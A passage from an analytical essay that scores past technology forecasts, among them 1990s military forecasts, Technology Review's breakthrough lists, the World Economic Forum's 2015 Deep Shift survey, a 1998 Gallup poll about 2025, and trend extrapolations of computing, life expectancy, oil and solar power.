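Forecasts of military technology from the 1990s did far better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. One was chief scientist and the other director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They discarded works that were vague or gave no date, which left a news magazine's compilation, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army study project, and Ralph Peters's 1991 novel *The War in 2020*. From these they drew 81 statements about ground warfare.

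Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any advanced country had tested and qualified such a system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark rather than an average, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best. The average mark across the statements was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) earned at least 0.5.

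They also counted 72 statements (89%) as correct because research in the areas covered had advanced and was continuing. This criterion is very weak, since a forecast of commercial fusion power would have met it in almost any year since the 1950s. Their *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, still reports accuracy of 76% or better, depending on the definition.

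Several features of the study pushed the score up. The marking rule covers only claims about capability, so a forecast of a weapon that no army ever bought in quantity could count in full. The rule also has no penalty for forecasting something too late. One forecast was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles from their guns in the 1980s. Mullins's rule would have marked that forecast wrong for being decades out. The markers worked for the Army, which develops such technology, and the purpose of the study was to find out whether forecasts like these could guide the Army's research spending.

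Other choices lowered the score. Kott and Perconti turned hedged statements, such as that a system was possible if research went well, into flat claims that it would exist. They also graded every forecast two years before the deadline.

The difference between types of technology is more convincing than the overall score, because the same people scored both groups by the same rule. Statements about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap is statistically significant whether or not a half mark counts as a success. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons that fire at targets in direct view.

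Part of that weakness comes from contradictory forecasts in the list. It includes a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and O'Hanlon's forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. There is a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could come true, so these four of the category's nine forecasts could earn at most two marks in total. Leaving out all four would raise the average for physical technologies only slightly, and the gap with information technologies would remain.

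### Ten breakthroughs a year

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) studied the lists of ten emerging technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors had said these technologies would "soon have a profound impact" on the economy and daily life, so Funk judged them by their sales, mostly in 2015. He excluded seven of the 40 because he could find no market figures for terms as vague as "enviromatics" and "untangling code".

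Of the remaining 33, four (12%) had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, among them nanowires, injectable tissue and cell-phone viruses. Funk's figures are generous in places because he looked up "big data" for "data mining" and "smart grid" for "power grid control", which are larger markets than the ones the magazine named.

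Funk also looked for technologies the magazine had missed, which none of the other studies attempted. He found eight that had not taken off when the magazine's lists of breakthroughs appeared, never made those lists, and had sales above $10 billion in 2015. They included smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablets ($60 billion). Funk blames a habit of looking for the next big thing in university laboratories. The magazine's one-page descriptions concentrated on the underlying science and its leading researchers, but smartphones needed no new science of that kind.

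The list of misses is less rigorous than the list of hits. Funk took it from the business press after the fact, and he dates smartphones from the iPhone in 2007, although Nokia and BlackBerry were selling phones with email years earlier. Some of his categories overlap, since a fitness band can count as both wearable computing and part of the "internet of things". Even so, a reader of *Technology Review* in 2005 would have had little warning of smartphones, which changed daily life more than any other device over the next ten years.

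Sales are also an imperfect measure of impact, especially when a product is free. Funk excluded "universal translation" for lack of market reports, yet hundreds of millions of people now translate on their phones for free. The 2015 cut-off was early for some entries. Funk put the market for natural language processing, from the 2001 list, at between $1 billion and $5 billion. It is the field behind today's AI chatbots, whose makers sell many times that amount. The editors picked the right technology, but the impact they expected "soon" took more than twenty years.

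### Findings that recur

| Study | Forecasts scored | When made | Test of success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 1967 | Panel's average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Various | Event within 30% window | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Mostly 1964–1980 | Event within 30% window | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 1991–2000 | Working system by 2020 | 76% |
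| Funk | 33 | 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

The study that tested only whether a technology existed had the highest total, and the one that tested whether people had bought a great deal of it had the lowest. Kott and Perconti recommend the existence test to other researchers because it separates the state of a technology from market conditions. That suits a laboratory deciding what to research. Investors and city planners also need to know about market conditions, so Funk's test is more useful to them, even if its $10 billion threshold is arbitrary.

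The most consistent finding is that forecasts about information technology did better than forecasts about physical things. Albright found this for forecasts from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found it for forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why. Funk's four successes and eight misses all depend heavily on computing, so they can't be used to test whether information technology forecasts did better.

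The better record of computing forecasts may not reflect foresight. Nearly all the forecasts in these sets say that something will happen, and such statements tend to come true in a field where progress is fast. A forecaster who said yes to every proposal would therefore look good. A fairer test would include plausible things that computers did not go on to do. Still, forecasting about computing does not ensure success, since most of Kurzweil's claims concerned computing and more than half failed. The computing forecasts that Albright's judges liked best, such as pervasive business use of computers, were broad. Kurzweil's failed forecasts were mostly about how people would use the machines or what they would give up in return.

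Forecasts that extend measured data were also more accurate than other kinds in both studies that compared methods, but the same group ran both. The studies' detailed results differ. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's data, the events had happened and could be dated for 19 of 58 expert forecasts and 52 of 78 quantitative ones, so the experts did worse at predicting both whether and when.

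In both studies, forecasters were also as likely to be too early as too late. This seems at odds with the records of Kurzweil and Dixon, whose dates were usually too early, but timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. Mullins could date 236 of the 423 events in her analysis, and the early and late errors among those roughly cancelled out. Most of the other 187 had still not happened when she wrote in 2018, long after most of the deadlines. Some of these forecasts were about a growth rate or a continuing state of affairs, for which early and late mean little. The rest named a year that was too early, and counting them would shift the balance heavily towards early forecasts.

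## Surveys that asked when changes would arrive

Most of the forecasts in these statistical studies came from one author or a small team. A survey puts the same questions to hundreds of people, so nobody has to extract the claims from prose, and the pollster can publish how many respondents disagreed. Two surveys looked ahead to 2025. For the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), people in the technology industry estimated when 21 changes would happen. In 1998, the polling firm Gallup asked ordinary Americans whether various events would happen by 2025, including the election of a woman president and contact with aliens.

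### How 816 answers became 21 dates

A council of software executives, academics and officials wrote the questions for *Deep Shift*, starting from six megatrends. "People and the internet" covered wearable and implanted devices, and "computing, communications and storage everywhere" covered the falling cost of all three. The "Internet of Things" meant cheap sensors in homes, clothes and cities. The fourth megatrend was artificial intelligence and big data. The "sharing economy and distributed trust" combined services such as Uber with the blockchain, a shared record of transactions that needs no bank or other central keeper. The "digitization of matter" meant 3D printing.

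The council turned these megatrends into 21 "tipping points", defined as the moments when a technology becomes mainstream. It launched the survey in March 2015 and received 816 responses. The report describes the respondents as executives and experts from information and communications technology. The World Economic Forum's *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015), an article about the results, adds young people and academics. The respondents were not a random sample, and people who answer a survey about the future of software probably expect more of software than most people do.

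For each tipping point, respondents chose a range of years, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The World Economic Forum averaged the answers to get an expected year but left out everyone who had said "never". This made the average year earlier, and the more people said "never", the bigger the effect.

Leaving out the "never" answers had the largest effect on the item about the first AI machine on a corporate board. The published year is 2026, 11 years after the survey, but 30.5% of respondents said it would never happen. The council considered counting each "never" as a number such as 50 but judged this less sound. If 50 means years, the average becomes 0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50, or about 23 years, which moves the date from 2026 to 2038. The same calculation moves the date for storing 10% of the world's GDP on blockchains, which 20.4% thought would never happen, from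 2027 to 2035. The date for driverless cars stays at 2026 because only 1% chose "never".

The council was right that counting "never" as 50 years is arbitrary, since counting it as 100 would move the average for the AI board member to 2053. The median, the year by which half of all respondents expected the change, is the same whether "never" counts as 50 years or 500. The report also gives the share of respondents who expected each change within ten years, which shows roughly where the median lies. For 20 of the 21 changes, more than half of respondents expected the change by 2025. The exception was the AI board member. These shares reflect what the group believed better than the average years do, so the outcomes below are for 2025 where possible.

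### The 21 tipping points after 2025

Good measurements exist for internet use, smartphones and robotaxis. ITU counts internet users, and *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) estimates smartphone ownership. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the size of the largest American robotaxi fleet. Only market estimates or scattered reports exist for items such as connected clothes and AI in auditing, so those entries are rough. A "first" in the table is a single event, and an "amount" is a share or volume of use that the technology has to reach.

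| Tipping point | Type | Average year | Expected by 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic pharmacist in the US | First | 2021 | 86.5% | Arguably true before the survey |
| 3D-printed car in production | First | 2022 | 84.1% | Partly (small makers use many printed parts) |
| Government replaces its census with big data | First | 2023 | 82.9% | No, unless population registers count |
| Implantable mobile phone on sale | First | 2023 | 81.7% | No |
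| Transplant of a 3D-printed liver | First | 2024 | 76.4% | No |
| Government collects tax via a blockchain | First | 2023 | 73.1% | Yes, on a small scale |
| City of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | First | 2026 | 63.7% | Literally true before the survey |
| AI machine on a corporate board | First | 2026 | 45.2% | Only as an adviser or observer |
| 10% of people wear connected clothes | Amount | 2022 | 91.2% | No, though smartwatches may come close |
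| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | Amount | 2018 | 91.0% | No |
| 1 trillion sensors online | Amount | 2022 | 89.2% | No (about 20 billion connected devices) |
| 10% of reading glasses connected | Amount | 2023 | 85.5% | No (about 1% at most) |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | Amount | 2023 | 84.4% | Near miss (74% online) |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | Amount | 2025 | 81.1% | No (well under 1%) |
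| 90% of people use smartphones | Amount | 2023 | 80.7% | No (54% at the end of 2024) |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | Amount | 2024 | 78.8% | No (74%) |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | Amount | 2026 | 78.2% | No (about 0.001% in late 2026) |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | Amount | 2025 | 75.4% | No, though many auditors use AI tools |
| Most home internet traffic is for appliances | Amount | 2024 | 69.9% | No (video dominates) |
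| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | Amount | 2025 | 67.2% | No |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | Amount | 2027 | 57.9% | Not yet (roughly 2.5%) |

### Eight firsts

The council described its tipping points as the moments when changes reach the mainstream, but eight of them are events that need to happen only once. A single transplant of a 3D-printed liver would have met the target without changing most patients' chances of getting a liver. Forecasts of such firsts are claims about what is technically possible, or close to it, and whether they came true depends heavily on how the event is defined.

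Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, has had far more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights for many years. Police officers direct its traffic by hand. Taken literally, this tipping point had been reached long before the survey, yet the average respondent put it in 2026, presumably because the item appeared under the heading "smart cities". Denmark replaced its census questionnaires with government registers in 1981, although the council probably had newer kinds of data in mind. A San Francisco hospital opened a robotic pharmacy in 2011, where human pharmacists supervised machines that prepared doses. In 2014, a Hong Kong investment firm said it had given an algorithm a vote on its board, but company law generally requires directors to be people or other companies, and later "AI board members" have mostly been observers.

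The tax forecast is the clearest success. Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin from 2018, through a company that converted the payments into dollars, but fewer than ten businesses used the system before the state closed it in 2019. El Salvador made taxes payable in bitcoin in 2021.

On a strict reading, only one of the eight items, the one on tax, came true. A generous reading raises the total to six by adding the pharmacist, the car, the census, the city and the board member. But four of those five had already happened by March 2015, so they are not evidence of foresight.

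The other two firsts, the printed liver and the implantable phone, have not happened under any interpretation. The council illustrated the printed liver with a boy in Beijing who had received a printed piece of spine in 2014. A spinal implant is a shaped piece of metal, while a liver is living tissue that needs blood vessels throughout, so the implant's success was weak evidence that a liver could be printed. For the implantable phone, the council cited research on linking brains to computers and an Intel forecast of practical versions by 2020. Brain-computer links have reached small trials in patients, but nobody sells an implanted phone. Demand may be as large an obstacle as engineering, since a phone in a pocket does the same job without surgery.

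### Thirteen amounts

None of the 13 shares and volumes reached its target by 2025. Even with Mullins's allowance of 30% on either side of the forecast year, eight of the 13 forecasts have failed. The deadlines for the other five fall between 2028 and 2030, and only the AI auditing forecast has much chance of being met.

Some of the answers were also inconsistent with each other. The average respondent expected 90% of people to have unlimited free online storage in 2018, but didn't expect 90% to have regular internet access until 2024. Of all respondents, 91% expected the storage forecast to come true by 2025, but only 79% expected the same of the internet access forecast. Since online storage requires internet access, at least 12% of respondents must have given answers that could not both be true. They were probably thinking of people like themselves, who were already connected. Free storage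 later became scarcer even for those people, as Google ended its unlimited free photo storage in 2021.

The targets for internet and smartphone use were also harder to reach than they sound. A target of 90% of the population includes babies, and about 8% of the world's people are under five. Even in North America, the most connected region, Shanahan and Bahia found that only 81% of people used mobile internet on their own device in 2024. The council's own text cited Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as places where smartphone use was close to 90% among adults, so a respondent could easily have been thinking only of adults, or of adults in one rich country.

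The blockchain item came closer to its target than its low support suggests. The World Economic Forum put the value of all bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of world GDP, though at 2015 prices it was nearer $4 billion. By the end of 2025, cryptocurrencies together had grown several hundredfold to about $3 trillion, or roughly 2.5% of world GDP, a quarter of the 10% target. Both the target and this comparison are loose, because they set the market price of a stock of assets against a year's output.

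### Confidence was no guide

The average respondent expected about 16 of the 21 changes to have happened by 2025, based on the sum of the "by 2025" percentages. Between one and six did, depending on how generously one interprets the predicted firsts.

More than 80% of respondents expected each of 11 changes by 2025. On the generous reading, three of those 11 came true, as did three of the other ten, which had less support. Support averaged 73% for the six successes and 79% for the 15 failures. With so few successes, that gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that respondents were surer of the things that happened. Support was also slightly higher on average for the amounts (79%) than for the firsts (74%), although a first only has to happen once. Doubts about the AI board member account for most of that difference.

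The respondents' doubts were no more accurate. The AI board member and the blockchain holdings got the most "never" answers. Driverless cars had the fewest doubters but missed their target by a factor of several thousand.

The majority view among respondents was right on two to five of the 21 changes, while a forecast that none would happen by 2025 would have been right on 15 to 20.

The survey's size could not have prevented this. A random sample of 816 people would have a sampling error of about three percentage points, but that figure only describes how well the sample measures a group's opinion, and the group itself can be wrong. Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if people err in different directions. All 13 amounts fell short of what most respondents expected, which suggests that the respondents shared an assumption. People who read the same trade press and sell to the same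 customers are unlikely to form independent views.

A survey also leaves out any change that nobody thought to ask about. The council made AI one of its six megatrends, and it advanced faster than the questions about auditing and boards suggested. But none of the 21 items was about software that writes text, answers questions or produces computer code, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2025. All six megatrends continued in some form. A reader who saw only the six headings in *Deep Shift* would have had a fair idea of the direction of the next decade but no idea how much would change.

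### Driverless cars

In 2020, Waymo, part of Google's parent Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service without human drivers to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. People who had said in 2015 that driverless cars would work within ten years were therefore right, at least for mapped areas of some cities, but the survey asked when such cars would make up 10% of all cars on American roads.

DiMauro reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, or about one for every 70,000 of the roughly 280 million cars and light trucks that Americans have. Meeting the target would take 28 million, which is 7,000 times Waymo's fleet, and counting its smaller competitors would make little difference. Waymo plans to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If the fleet then kept growing fivefold every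 14 months, which no car fleet has done for long, it would reach the target in about 2033. A manufacturer could get there sooner if it could make the cars it had already sold driverless with a software update.

Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on the 2025 target. Americans buy about 16 or 17 million new vehicles a year, so replacing 10% of the cars on the road would require every new vehicle sold for a year and a half to be driverless, and no technology takes over a market that suddenly. If driverless cars had gone on sale everywhere at the start of 2020 and gained ten percentage points of new sales every year, they would have reached 10% of the cars on the road in the second half of 2025. Battery-electric cars went on general sale in about 2010 and made up only about 8% of new American sales in 2024. The 78% of respondents who expected driverless cars to reach 10% by 2025 were in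 effect forecasting that they would go on sale almost at once and then spread many times faster than electric cars.

People use driverless cars a great deal where they operate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state figures of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which bears on the council's claim that driverless cars could reduce congestion. A car that drives an empty mile for every mile with a passenger adds traffic, unless the ride replaces a taxi that would have driven about as far without a fare.

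The council listed possible consequences for every tipping point, but few can be scored as right or wrong. For AI in decision-making, the World Economic Forum listed both job gains and job losses, and for wider internet access it listed both democratization and political fragmentation.

### Networks and phones

Mobile internet is the best-measured case of the gap between what a technology can do and how many people use it. Shanahan and Bahia report that the share of the world's people living outside the reach of a mobile broadband network fell from 19% in 2015 to 4% in 2024, while the share using mobile internet on their own device rose from 33% to 58%. The remaining 38% in 2024, about 3.1 billion people, lived within reach of a network but did not use mobile internet on their own device. Two-thirds of them owned no mobile phone of any kind.

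The council knew about part of this gap, writing in 2015 that more than 85% of people already lived near a phone mast that could carry internet traffic, but that access still had to be affordable. It was confident about the price, noting that smartphones were falling below $50 and that "nearly everyone will soon have a literal supercomputer in their pocket."

Price turned out to be the main obstacle. GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade body, found that at the end of 2025 the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of an average month's income. In sub-Saharan Africa, it cost them 76%. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) reports that networks cover 92% of Africans, while 28% use mobile internet on their own device.

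Adoption can also slow after years of progress. According to GSMA, about 160 million people came online in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. Demand for AI data centres has since pushed up the price of the memory chips that phones need. Those prices more than doubled in the six months to early 2026 and rose another 80–90% in the next three. Makers of cheap phones have passed the cost on to buyers. Two of the council's megatrends, AI and computing everywhere, are therefore now competing for memory chips, a conflict that surveys dating each technology separately could not have shown.

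Respondents were almost as confident that driverless cars would reach 10% of the American total (78%) as they were that 90% of people would have internet access (79%). Internet use got about two-thirds of the way to its target, rising from 43% in 2015 to 74% in 2025. Driverless cars, starting from a handful of test vehicles, got about one seven-thousandth of the way. Internet use got further because the phones, networks and shops already existed, while driverless car companies first had to make the technology work, then win approval city by city, and then pay for the vehicles. A respondent who thinks mainly about whether a technology will work has no reason to rate the two differently.

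### The 1998 Gallup poll

In 1998, Gallup and USA Today polled 1,055 Americans by telephone about the year 2025, a few years after Coates's team had finished its list for that year. The figures below come from Evans and Saad's *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, Gallup's review of the poll.

| Event by 2025 | Expected it in 1998 | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly new disease emerges | 76% | Yes |
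| A Black president | 69% | Yes (2008) |
| A woman president | 66% | No |
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | No |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No |
| Online shopping replaces physical stores | 56% | No (about a sixth of retail sales) |
| Widespread remote work | 52% | Arguably |
| Mass transit largely replaces cars | 38% | No |
| Most people are self-employed | 34% | No |
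| Space travel for ordinary Americans | 29% | No |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No |

Most people also expected gay marriage to be legal and commonplace (CNN, 2025). No American state allowed it in 1998, but the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. This forecast and the one of a Black president were among the poll's most accurate.

The majority forecasts about medicine did worst. People probably had recent good news in mind, since drug combinations that stopped AIDS from killing most patients who took them had arrived only two years before the poll, and scientists had just cloned a sheep. Treatment has since improved greatly, but the poll asked about cures. People with HIV who take their drugs can expect a nearly normal lifespan, and American cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since the early 1990s. Coates's team did much better than the public on lifespan. It forecast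 that most people in rich countries would live to 85, which was nearly right, while the poll's majority expected living to 100 to be routine.

The event that respondents most expected was also one of the safest to forecast, because new deadly diseases appear every few years. SARS, which emerged in 2002, would have made the forecast true long before COVID-19. The majority had not foreseen a pandemic that would close schools around the world.

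Gallup's ranking was more informative than the one in *Deep Shift*. The two events that Americans thought most likely both happened, and none of the four that fewer than 40% expected did. But Gallup's list included aliens and space travel for ordinary people, which were easy to doubt, and the Forum's survey had nothing so improbable. For events in the middle of the list, which 52% to 66% of respondents expected, the percentage was a poor guide to whether they would happen.

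Like the technology executives, the public expected too much change. The average respondent expected about six of the 12 events in the table, and two or three happened. With gay marriage added, the majority was right on seven or eight of 13, while someone who answered "no" to everything would have been right on nine or ten. But that person would have missed the Black president, gay marriage and the new disease, the most useful events on the list to foresee.

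### What a majority measures

Nearly the same share of respondents expected a Black president (69%) as a woman president (66%), but only the first prediction came true. In 2016 a woman won the popular vote for president by nearly three million votes but lost the election. Two-thirds may have been a reasonable level of confidence in both cases, so one outcome for each question can't show whether respondents judged well. Testing their judgment would require many questions with similar levels of support, and a check on whether about two-thirds of those predictions came true.

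A narrow majority is even weaker evidence. In Gallup's poll, 52% expected widespread remote work, which was within sampling error of half, so a second poll of a thousand people might have found the opposite majority. Experts can divide just as evenly, as they did when the Pew Research Center asked them in 2014 whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. Such results are useful as evidence that people disagreed.

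Wording can also determine whether a poll finds a majority. In the Gallup poll, 53% thought "average Americans" would have a better quality of life by 2025, but only 43% thought the middle class would, although most people would call the average American middle-class. This ten-point difference between nearly identical questions is larger than the margin behind several of the poll's majorities.

Some answers reflected mood more than expectation. A majority (57%) expected the crime rate to be worse by 2025, but violent crime fell by more than a third between 1998 and 2024. Even so, in nearly every year since the poll, most Americans have told Gallup that crime is rising. The poll also found that 62% expected moral values to decline, which no statistic can check. The pessimists were at least right about how people would feel. CNN notes that about 60% of Americans were satisfied with the way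 things were going in 1998, compared with 24% now.

Surveys like these are most useful as the kind of baseline Muehlhauser recommended. Where the Gallup poll overlaps with the futurists' books, it can show whether a forecast was surprising. Dixon expected home working to spread, but so did about half of Americans, so he deserves only modest credit. A futurist who predicted in 1998 that stores would survive online shopping would have disagreed with the majority and been right.

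## Extrapolated curves compared with measured data

The technology executives and the Gallup respondents gave opinions, whereas trend extrapolation forecasts by extending a measured past rate of change. It had the better record in both studies that compared methods. Its main weakness is that a small error in the rate makes the forecast less accurate with each year it covers.

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its level *x* after *t* years is

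*x* = *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *x*₀ is the starting level and *d* is the doubling time in years. Kurzweil likes to tell audiences that doubling every year means growing a thousandfold in ten years, as Fortune reports. Over 20 years it means growing a millionfold, but only if the doubling time really is a year.

| Doubling time | Growth after 20 years | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
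| 12 months | 1,050,000 times | 20 |
| 14 months | 145,000 times | 23 |
| 18 months | 10,300 times | 30 |
| 24 months | 1,000 times | 40 |
| 36 months | 100 times | 60 |

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 12 months when it is 14 will overstate the level in 20 years about sevenfold. The same mistake makes a forecast of when the quantity will reach a fixed level only three years too early.

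Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large such errors usually are. They collected cost records for 53 technologies. For each past date in the records, they estimated the rate of change from the previous few years and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

Their model treats each year's change in cost as a fixed average plus a random shock with a permanent effect. The squared error in the logarithm of cost should then grow roughly in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in estimating the average rate. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so error in the estimated rate accounts for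 four-fifths of the expected squared error. The measured errors grew in much this way. Beyond about 11 years, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, after inflation, for 49 twentieth-century machines. The doubling time shortened from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and then to about one year, and he assumed it would keep shortening. He estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his 1999 book, he predicted that a $1,000 machine would match the brain in 2019. The essay gives a date of around 2020 in one passage and around 2023 in another,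 and its formula matches the later date.

Graphics cards offer the most calculation for the money. In September 2018, Nvidia launched one at $999 that performs about 13 trillion calculations a second. Adjusted for inflation, Kurzweil's $1,000 bought about 20 trillion, which is a thousandth of his figure for the brain and about 1/27 of what his formula gives for 2019. Starting from the formula's value for 2001, computing per dollar had doubled every 17 or 18 months, rather than about every 13 as he had forecast.

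Progress then slowed. The $999 card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 performs 56 trillion calculations a second, about four times as many as the 2018 card. At that pace, $1,000 will not buy the computing power Kurzweil attributed to a human brain until the 2040s. His forecast comes closer if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. Nvidia advertises about 1,800 trillion of these operations a second for the 2025 card, roughly a tenth of his target.

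Other estimates of the brain's speed differ widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 10¹⁴, a speed that $1,000 in 1999 money bought by about 2025. Kurzweil argued that even an error of several factors of ten in the brain estimate would move his date by only a few years. That is true if computing doubles every year, because a tenfold error then moves the date by a little over three years. At the recent pace, it moves the date by about nine years.

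His curve depended on transistors getting faster as they shrank. Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, so a chip could switch faster without using more power for its size. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended when lower voltages made transistors leak too much current. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and the fastest chips for personal computers now run at about 6 gigahertz. If speed had doubled every two years since 2004, they would run at several thousand gigahertz.

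Luu recalls that engineers expected the slowdown. He attributes the apparent acceleration around 2000 to companies racing to beat the industry's published roadmap for shrinking transistors. They did beat it for a few years, but nobody in the business expected that to last. Kurzweil's account of the past was sounder than his forecasts, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies that also found computing improving faster than exponentially over long periods.

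Even an engineer who knew about Dennard scaling could have been too pessimistic, because chip makers got around the limit on speed by putting thousands of simple processors on one chip. This design suits graphics and turned out to suit neural networks too. Kurzweil correctly predicted that a new method would take over when the old one ran out, but he expected it to be carbon nanotubes, with no loss of pace. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2012, only two years later than the essay forecast, because governments, unlike the owner of a $1,000 machine, could buy more chips and electricity.

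### Adding a year every year

In the same essay, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year every year. He meant remaining life expectancy. If it rises by more than a year while a person ages by a year, that person gets no closer to death on average.

The starting figure was already wrong. Luu points out that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year at the time, and by about 0.1 in the groups that lived longest. The world average was rising by 0.3, mainly because poorer countries were catching up.

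American life expectancy at birth rose from 77 in 2001 to 79 in 2024, or less than a tenth of a year annually. On Kurzweil's path, it would have been about 97 in 2024. Americans aged 65 could expect about 18 more years at the start of the century and just under 20 in 2024. According to Luu, Kurzweil gave a new date of 2029 in 2016, which was 18 years later than the date he had forecast 15 years earlier.

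A straight line predicted life expectancy better than his curve did. Adding 0.3 years annually to the 2001 world average gives almost exactly the 2024 figure of 73 years, despite the pandemic. The same method overestimates U.S. life expectancy by two or three years, because progress against heart disease slowed and drug overdoses killed many younger adults.

Demographers could already explain why the life expectancy curve would not steepen. Most of the twentieth century's gain came from saving children and young adults, and a country can do that only once. By 1990, researchers had calculated that preventing every American death before the age of 50 would add only about three and a half years to life expectancy. Further gains have to come from slowing the diseases of old age, which is much harder. Kurzweil expected biotechnology to do this. His essay *Reinventing humanity* predicts the full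 effects of a genetic revolution by 2020, and cites an estimate that preventing half of all medically preventable conditions would add 150 years. The historical curve did not support this separate forecast about medicine.

### Oil and sunlight

The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that American oil output would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He assumed that output follows a bell-shaped curve whose total area equals the oil that drillers can recover, so the peak comes when about half of that oil has been extracted. In 1998 two oil industry veterans, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, applied similar reasoning to world output in *Scientific American* and expected conventional oil output to begin falling before 2010.

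For ten years Campbell and Laherrère seemed to be right, as the price of a barrel rose from under $15 to a brief high of $147 in 2008. But world oil output has grown from about 74 million barrels a day in 1998 to nearly 100 million. The high price made it worthwhile to extract oil from shale, and American output, which had fallen to 5 million barrels a day in 2008, is now over 13 million, well above Hubbert's peak of 9.6 million. Most people who worried about peak oil were worried about total output, but Campbell and Laherrère wrote about conventional oil. Their forecast did better on that measure, since output of conventional crude has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s.

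Curves that level off or turn down are often more realistic than exponential ones, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes several S-shaped versions. But these curves need a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. For oil, the ceiling depended on the price, which the curve did not include.

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report, had the world reaching about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that level early in 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Each edition showed annual installations staying about level from then on, but installations kept rising. The agency says its scenarios show where existing policies lead, though governments and companies planned around them,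 and scenarios that err in the same direction every year are a poor basis for planning.

Farmer and Lafond forecast solar module prices by extending the past trend. Modules cost $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013, and since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10% a year. Continuing at that rate would give about 30 cents in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report a typical 2023 cost of $260 per kilowatt, or about 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. The forecast was good, and the 2015 formulas also reflected its uncertainty, giving about a two-thirds chance of a 2023 price between 15 and 62 cents and a 5% chance that modules in 2030 would cost more than in 2013.

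In a 2011 interview, Kurzweil said that solar output was doubling every two years and was eight doublings, or 16 years, from meeting all the world's energy needs. Output has doubled about every two and a third years since 2010, so he was nearly right about the rate when the official outlooks were badly wrong. But with one year left, solar supplies only 8 or 9% of the world's electricity and less than 5% of its energy. Most of the error was in his starting point. Reaching 100% in eight doublings requires a starting share of about 0.4%, but solar's true share of energy was under 0.1%.

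Growth curves like these cannot continue indefinitely. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so they expect deployment to slow before then.

### The productivity bet

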